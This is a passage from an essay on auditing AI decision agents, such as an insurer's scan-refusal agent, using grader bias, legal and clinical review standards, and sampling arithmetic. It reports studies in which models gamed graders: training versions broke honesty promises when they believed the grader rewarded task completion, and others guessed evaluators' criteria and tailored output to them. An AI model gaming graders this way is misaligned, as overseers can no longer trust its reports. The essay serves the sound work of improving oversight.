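The order of the answers mattered even more. When the researchers swapped the two answers in a pair, the grader chose a different winner 55.4% of the time. These models are from older generations, so the rate may not apply to current ones, but the test is easy to repeat. An organisation can run every comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the winner changes.

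Newer graders also show bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) examines ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and finds that graders become biased when they are told whether an answer is their own or another model's. Removing the author's name from the file is an easy precaution.

Length influences some AI graders, as it did the people who rated forecasters' rationales. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four AI graders it tested. It also warns that high overall agreement with people can conceal a grader's peculiarities. If longer answers are usually better, a grader that mostly counts words will usually agree with experts but will overrate long, bad answers.

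Confident writing may have a similar effect. Some of the damaged security reports kept a firm conclusion but lost the reasoning behind it. Okada and colleagues' simple grader accepted one because the report mentioned the devices' roles and known vulnerabilities, although the report never explained why the alert had gone off. The full method at least partly identified the problem in 10 of 12 such reports. Specific questions seem to help, and a criterion can also target overconfidence directly, as one of the Explanation Quality Markers does.

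A persuasive argument for the wrong answer is harder to guard against. *RAudit* offers only indirect evidence of this, because the models misled by wrong hints were solving problems, not grading. A wrong hint lowered their accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points, even on school maths. A grader that reads an agent's case for refusing a loan could be misled in a similar way. Like a physician checking prescriptions, it may do better if it reaches its own view before it sees the agent's.

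### Training towards the grader

Developers also use graders in training, where high scores are rewarded. A model may then learn to do good work, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart.

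Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often the copies broke that promise.

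| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward. The researchers found the same trend, on average, in 14 coding tests about trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the models' sensitivity changed comparatively little during training. The strength of the tendency varied across tests. The percentages come from training versions of an older model, so they do not describe a product people use today.

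Højmark and colleagues used invented documents because a capable model may recognise that a preference stated in its instructions is a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised this and chose the users' preferred style, apparently because it inferred that the evaluator wanted that style.

This is a serious problem for anyone who audits with the same rubric that a developer used in training. Suppose an agent looks for alternative explanations in half of its decisions. Its notes mention alternatives in 80% of the cases where it looked and 20% of the cases where it didn't. An auditor who sees a mention can then be 80% sure that the agent looked. Suppose the developer then rewards such mentions until they appear in 98% of all notes, while the agent looks no more often than before. An auditor who sees a mention can now be only 50% sure, the same as without reading the notes. The grader still scores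 the text accurately, but the score no longer gives information about the work. Google's accidental penalty had a comparable effect on what its model wrote about shortcuts.

Training on a rubric can also improve the reasoning itself, if the easiest way to write convincingly about alternatives is to look for them. To find out whether it has, an auditor needs evidence that the developer did not reward, such as planted faults or an expert's review of the underlying files. Keeping some criteria secret helps, but less so with a model that tries to guess them. Højmark and colleagues cite early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their work to it. A criterion that requires a matching entry in the tool log is harder to satisfy with words alone, though an agent could learn to open files it never uses.

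## One AI decision reviewed under each standard

Companies that use AI already help decide whether some patients get care. Since January 2026, patients in six US states have needed advance approval from Medicare, the federal health insurer mainly for older people, for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies handle these requests under a pilot called WISeR, and the government invited them to use AI. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every refusal. But the regulator wrote to one company in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". The case below is invented because the regulator's letters do not show how any individual patient fared.

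### The refused scan

A 58-year-old bus driver has had back pain for five weeks. Her family doctor asks a public health insurer to pay for an MRI scan of her lower spine, and an AI agent handles the request. This is the decision record, shortened to ten lines:

1. **Request, 20 March:** the family doctor asks for a scan and attaches three documents.
2. **Policy:** the insurer pays after six weeks of physiotherapy, or at once if there are signs of worsening nerve damage.
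3. **Family doctor's notes, 2 March:** back pain, normal strength in both legs.
4. **Physiotherapist's report, 17 March:** two weeks of treatment completed.
5. **Neurologist's letter, 18 March:** the left foot is weak, and weaker than a week ago. Please scan urgently.
6. **Guideline the agent found:** early scans rarely change treatment for back pain without signs of nerve damage.
7. **Tool log:** the agent opened every document between 09:14 and 09:15.
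8. **Written reasoning:** "Physiotherapy incomplete. No signs of nerve damage. Scan almost certain not to change treatment."
9. **Letter to the patient:** "You have not completed six weeks of physiotherapy. A scan is almost certain not to change your treatment."
10. **Result:** refused at 09:16. A staff physician approved the refusal 40 seconds later without comment.

The agent ignored the neurologist's letter and made an overconfident claim about the scan. The record leaves out what happened to the driver's foot, so reviewers cannot judge the decision by its outcome.

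Real agents make this kind of mistake. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated administrative work for hospitals and insurers. On the insurer's coverage reviews, the best agent passed 41.3% of attempts. Invented facts accounted for only 0.8% of all 5,886 failed attempts. Much more often, an agent saw the relevant evidence but applied the criteria wrongly. The agents ran on models that are no longer the newest.

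### Under the tradecraft standards

US intelligence evaluators grade finished reports, so they would start with the letter to the patient. It looks respectable on its own, with two clear sentences and the main point first. Most of its faults appear only when an evaluator compares it with the rest of the record.

| Standard | Finding |
|---|---|
| Sources | The agent relied on an examination from 2 March, although a specialist had examined her since. |
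| Uncertainty | "Almost certain" means 95–99%. The guideline gives no such figure and does not cover patients with nerve damage. |
| Information and assumptions | The agent stated as fact that there were no signs of nerve damage. |
| Alternatives | The agent did not consider that a trapped nerve might explain the weak foot. |
| Relevance | The agent told her which treatment to finish, but not what to do if her foot got worse. |
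| Argument | The reasons are clear but omit the main evidence on the other side. |
| Change from earlier judgments | Cannot be answered, because the record contains no earlier decisions. |
| Accuracy | The agent had evidence that she qualified for an immediate scan. |
| Visual material | Not needed. |

Of the three reviews, this one is best at catching the overconfident claim. An agent that followed ODNI's rules on uncertainty might have written that early scans seldom help people with ordinary back pain, but that new weakness in a leg would change the answer. It would then have had a reason to check the file for leg weakness.

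The record cannot show whether "almost certain" was an estimate or only a turn of phrase. To learn how often such claims are right, the insurer would need results for many similar patients, including some who had the scan.

The tradecraft standards also give the driver no remedy. They contain no rule for when a fault is serious enough to overturn a decision, so an evaluator could rate the agent's treatment of alternatives "poor" and the refusal would still stand.

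### Under the legal tests

Suppose the driver could challenge the refusal under both the American and the Canadian test. Under *State Farm*, a judge would find that the agent had failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, the policy's exception for nerve damage, and that its explanation ran counter to the neurologist's letter. But the judge would not find the refusal too implausible to defend, since many reviewers who had not seen the letter would refuse a scan after two weeks of physiotherapy.

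Under *State Farm*, a decision also must not rely on improper factors, and the record is too incomplete to establish whether this one did. It does not include the agent's standing instructions, which might be to apply the policy or to keep approvals below a monthly target. A judge might ask about them because a reviewer can have a financial incentive to deny requests. In WISeR, for example, contractors can earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim.

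Under *Vavilov*, the agent had to respond to the driver's main argument, the neurologist's letter, but it did not. It also should have given fuller reasons than two sentences, because she could lose the normal use of her foot.

A judge would probably send the case back under either test. The staff physician could not justify the refusal by testifying that he had read the neurologist's letter and found it unconvincing, because he recorded no such reason at the time. The record also doesn't show whether he used his own judgment. The forty seconds suggest he did not, but he might have studied the file before the agent finished.

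Judges would have little interest in the overconfident claim. If the neurologist had never written, they would probably uphold the refusal because the physiotherapy was unfinished, despite the exaggeration. Judges also see a refusal only if the patient challenges it, and *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that help patients obtain care, notes that patients in households earning under $50,000 are among the least likely to do so.

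### Under structured clinical review

A doctor who handles scan requests would divide the decision into phases and judge each one. The usual phases don't fit well, because a refusal involves no procedure or operation. Three phases suit the agent's work better, and a review on Hutchinson and colleagues' six-point scale might look like this:

- **Gathering the evidence, 6:** the agent found the right policy and opened every document.
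- **Weighing the evidence, 1:** it preferred a normal examination from 2 March to a specialist's finding of weakness on 18 March. Delay could leave her with permanent weakness.
- **Telling the patient, 1:** it gave no advice about getting help if the weakness spread.
- **Overall, 1:** the agent should have passed this case to a doctor at once.

The last comment identifies a fault that an analyst or a judge could easily miss. Whatever the policy allowed, somebody needed to act on the weakening foot. The scale accounts for danger, so the agent would have scored higher if the letter it ignored had been about a stiff neck.

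However, a doctor judges the agent against good medical practice, not the insurer's legal powers. If the policy had excluded this scan, the doctor might still condemn a refusal that the insurer had no power to change. The score would also depend on which doctor reviewed the case, since doctors often disagree about the same notes.

None of the three reviews can show whether the agent weighed the neurologist's letter and dismissed it or overlooked it. The insurer could test this by rerunning the case with the same weakness reported in the family doctor's notes. If the agent then approves the scan, it probably neglects specialists' letters. If it still refuses, it may be misapplying the policy's exception, which needs a different fix.

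### Five points of comparison

| | Tradecraft standards | Legal tests | Structured clinical review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record required** | the finished report, plus its sources if the evaluator is to check it | everything the decision-maker had, and the reasons given at the time | the full case notes, in order |
| **Criteria** | nine standards, eight of them on a four-point scale | four grounds in the US; coherence, fit with facts and law, and a response to main arguments in Canada | good practice in each phase, with a score and written comments |
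| **Reviewer** | trained evaluators | a judge, usually not an expert in the subject | a doctor who does similar work |
| **Deference** | little, because evaluators rate the analysis itself | considerable, because a defensible decision stands | some, because good doctors can differ |
| **Consequence of failure** | a low rating, and lessons for training | the decision falls or goes back | a second review, retraining or a change to the service |

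An insurer can combine the standards. The legal tests supply a threshold for reopening a case, and a doctor can judge which cases are urgent. The insurer needs to give an AI grader two narrower questions: did the agent explain why it discounted each document that favoured payment, and does the source for each strong claim cover this patient? Asking these would have exposed both faults in the driver's case.

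### Ten thousand refusals

Suppose the insurer refuses 10,000 requests a year and 5% of the refusals are badly reasoned. The AI grader catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Badly reasoned | Soundly reasoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The grader classifies 89.5% of all the files correctly, but fewer than one in three of its flags is correct. The insurer therefore has three people review each flag. It also has them review 300 randomly chosen unflagged refusals to find out what the grader misses.

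The hours needed depend on how carefully the reviewers read. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide to reporting such studies, cites a method that stops each review after 20 minutes and notes that longer reviews often find more. Doctors who tried Strahl and colleagues' form for disability reports took 57 minutes on average.

| | Reviews | Hours at 20 minutes | Hours at 30 minutes | Hours at 57 minutes |
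|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 flagged refusals | 4,050 | 1,350 | 2,025 | 3,848 |
| 300 unflagged refusals | 900 | 300 | 450 | 855 |
| Total | 4,950 | 1,650 | 2,475 | 4,703 |

At half an hour per review, the work would take one person about a year and a half. Having three people read all 10,000 files would take 15,000 hours.

Three reviewers can be much more accurate than one. Suppose each is as accurate as the grader, recognising 80% of bad reasoning and wrongly rejecting 10% of sound reasoning, and that the reviewers and the grader all make mistakes independently. A majority of three would uphold about 358 of the 400 correct flags and about 27 of the 950 wrong ones. The insurer could get the same verdicts with about 3,000 reviews instead of 4,050 by using the third reviewer only when the first two disagree.

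The unflagged sample is harder to interpret. Only three or four of its 300 files would be badly reasoned. The majority would identify about three of them but would also wrongly judge about eight sound files to be badly reasoned. If the insurer projected those results onto all 8,650 unflagged files, it would conclude that the grader had missed more than 300 cases, when the true number is 100. Even with perfect reviewers, finding three bad files in a sample of 300 would be consistent with about 18 to 250 missed cases.

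The insurer can reduce false findings by counting only faults that reviewers can locate in the record, such as an unanswered letter. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides about 100,000 disputes over veterans' benefits a year, has a similar rule. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes it in its testimony *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). The Board's staff attorneys check about 300 randomly chosen draft decisions a month, looking only for "undebatable" errors. Their chief and a majority of the attorneys must agree on each error, and the judge who signed the draft may still leave it in place.

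This rule should keep false alarms low, but it can let weak explanations through. Over three years, the court above the Board sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not adequately explained its findings. The Board estimated its own accuracy at 87.5% for one group of cases. Both figures can be right because veterans do not choose their appeals at random and the court applies a different standard. An insurer that counted only undebatable errors could likewise report high accuracy even if many of its refusals would fail in court.

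### One flaw in thousands of files

Hospital peer review developed to check many doctors, who make different mistakes. If one AI agent handles every request, a single flaw could cause most of the insurer's 500 bad refusals. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a study of teams of AI models, finds that copies of one model fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Mixing different models prevents some of these shared failures, but some tasks are hard for all of them.

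A flaw can also be concentrated in a few files. Suppose the agent fails to read handwritten letters properly, and 200 of the 10,000 files contain one. A random sample of 300 would include only about six of those files. The 3/*n* rule would still give a limit for the overall error rate, but the rate among files with handwritten letters could be much higher. The insurer should sample separately from groups of files that might cause different problems.

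The best reply is that a repeated flaw is easier to find and fix. Once reviewers understand the bus driver's case, the insurer can search its logs for every refusal in which the agent opened a specialist's letter and never mentioned it. The search could also find many of the 100 cases that the grader missed. A hospital can't correct hundreds of decisions by discovering what one doctor did wrong. But the search works only if the flaw shows up in the logs, and it would miss cases in which the agent mentioned a letter but misunderstood it.

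### A grader with the same blind spot

The flagging arithmetic is based on the grader catching 80% of the agent's real mistakes. If the insurer measured that rate on planted faults, the true rate may be lower, because the grader may share the agent's misconceptions. If the grader catches only half of the real mistakes, it misses 250 bad refusals instead of 100, and the number of flags falls from 1,350 to 1,200. A manager who watched only the number of flags might think the agent had improved.

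Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for a simpler case, in which two models judge the same claims. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the models' errors are independent, the share of false claims that both accept is 4%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, the share is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%.

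Those two correlations come from tests of 15 open-weight models, in which Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs, from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted hardly differed, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another method of reading the internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse. A more accurate grader may therefore help more than one from a different developer.

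Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether models come from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds substantially more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, while *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that graders from different providers are about as correlated as graders from the same one. In χ-Bench, the leading Claude agent passed 28.0% of attempts when graded by a Claude model but 21.8% when graded by GLM-5.2. The GPT-5.5 agent scored 20.9% with both graders. These results are consistent with other researchers' findings that graders favour models from their own family, though one comparison can't prove favouritism.

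Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* graders have an average error correlation of *φ*, they supply the equivalent of this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

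The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, and on two other sets of questions it did better.

Part of the best reply to this objection is that human reviewers also share mistakes. On Kohli's measure, though, human annotators did better than the models and were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. Some errors that models share are also unusually easy to detect. Gorbett and colleagues present each claim together with its opposite. The insurer could ask both the agent and the grader whether the driver meets the exception for nerve damage, and separately whether she fails to meet it. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error, and the insurer can detect it without knowing the right answer.

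If two models consistently rely on the same false claim, this check does not catch the error. Only the human review of unflagged files would catch it, which is a reason to keep that sample even though it is expensive and imprecise.

### No ordinary agent to compare with

A hospital reviewer asks what a competent colleague would have done, but AI agents have no comparable body of accepted practice. What other agents usually do would be a poor substitute, partly because it would set a low and unstable standard. In χ-Bench, the GPT-5.5 agent passed 32% of its attempts at the insurer's coverage reviews, but it passed all three attempts on only 12% of the tasks.

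When a standard compares an AI agent with its peers, the obvious peers are human reviewers who do the same job. People reviewed scan requests long before AI agents did, and an experienced medical reviewer can say how to treat a neurologist's letter. The legal tests don't need a peer group, because a judge compares the reasons given for the decision with the record.

A human standard still needs some adjustment. A tired nurse with forty files to finish might reasonably skim an attachment, but an agent can read every page in seconds and has less excuse for missing one. But a nurse puzzled by two conflicting examinations could phone the neurologist. If the insurer has given the agent no way to do that, reviewers should fault the agent for not passing the case to someone who could.

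### A model that changes before the review

By the time reviewers reach the driver's case, the insurer may have replaced the agent's model. The new model may not have the flaw they find, and it may have different ones.

An update can also make the grader less reliable without anyone changing the grader. The insurer can estimate the true rate of bad refusals from the share of files that the grader flags:

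$$\text{bad refusals} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-flag rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-flag rate}}$$

With the original figures, this gives (13.5% − 10%)/(80% − 10%), or 5%, which is correct. Now suppose the new version makes just as many mistakes but explains them more persuasively, so the grader catches only 60% of them. The share flagged falls to 12.5%. An insurer that still assumes a catch rate of 80% will calculate a bad-refusal rate of 3.6% and wrongly conclude that the system has improved.

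In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found this problem in software-repair agents, whose repairs could be checked with tests. AI graders accepted failed repairs more often when they came from more capable agents. When Li corrected a new version's score using the grader's error rates on the old version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

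Old decisions are still worth reviewing despite these findings. The decision record stays the same after an update, and the driver is still entitled to a properly reasoned decision. If the insurer keeps the old model, it can also rerun her case. To compare versions, it can give both the same requests and have people review the results, as Li recommends. The AI grader would save little of that human work. When people labelled 80 tasks, adding a grader's verdicts narrowed Li's margin of error by only 5%.

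### Criticism and its effect on an agent

A doctor who learns that she overlooked a specialist's letter may read the next one more carefully because she is embarrassed or fears for her job. An AI agent cannot lose a licence, and it will not remember the review unless someone gives it that information. The insurer can add a line about specialists' letters to the agent's instructions. But if a developer trains the agent on reviewers' comments, it may learn to mention such letters without giving them any weight.

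But criticism does not reliably improve human decisions either. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, studied the veterans' board, where for nearly 15 years staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of judges' draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the opinion. Across nearly 600,000 cases, the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or courts reversed the decisions. Ho and colleagues blame the programme's conflicting goals of correcting errors and reporting high accuracy. A better-designed programme might have taught the judges more.

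An agent's developer can at least test whether a correction worked, in a way that a hospital can't test a doctor's retraining. The developer can rerun the 400 bad refusals that the grader caught, along with several hundred sound ones, and count how many decisions change in each group.

Penalties have to deter the organisation behind the agent. WISeR contractors lose their payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and they earn less if they score poorly on quality measures. But a contractor that profits from refusals risks little when patients don't appeal. The regulator could close this gap by also withholding payment for badly reasoned refusals that reviewers find in a random sample.
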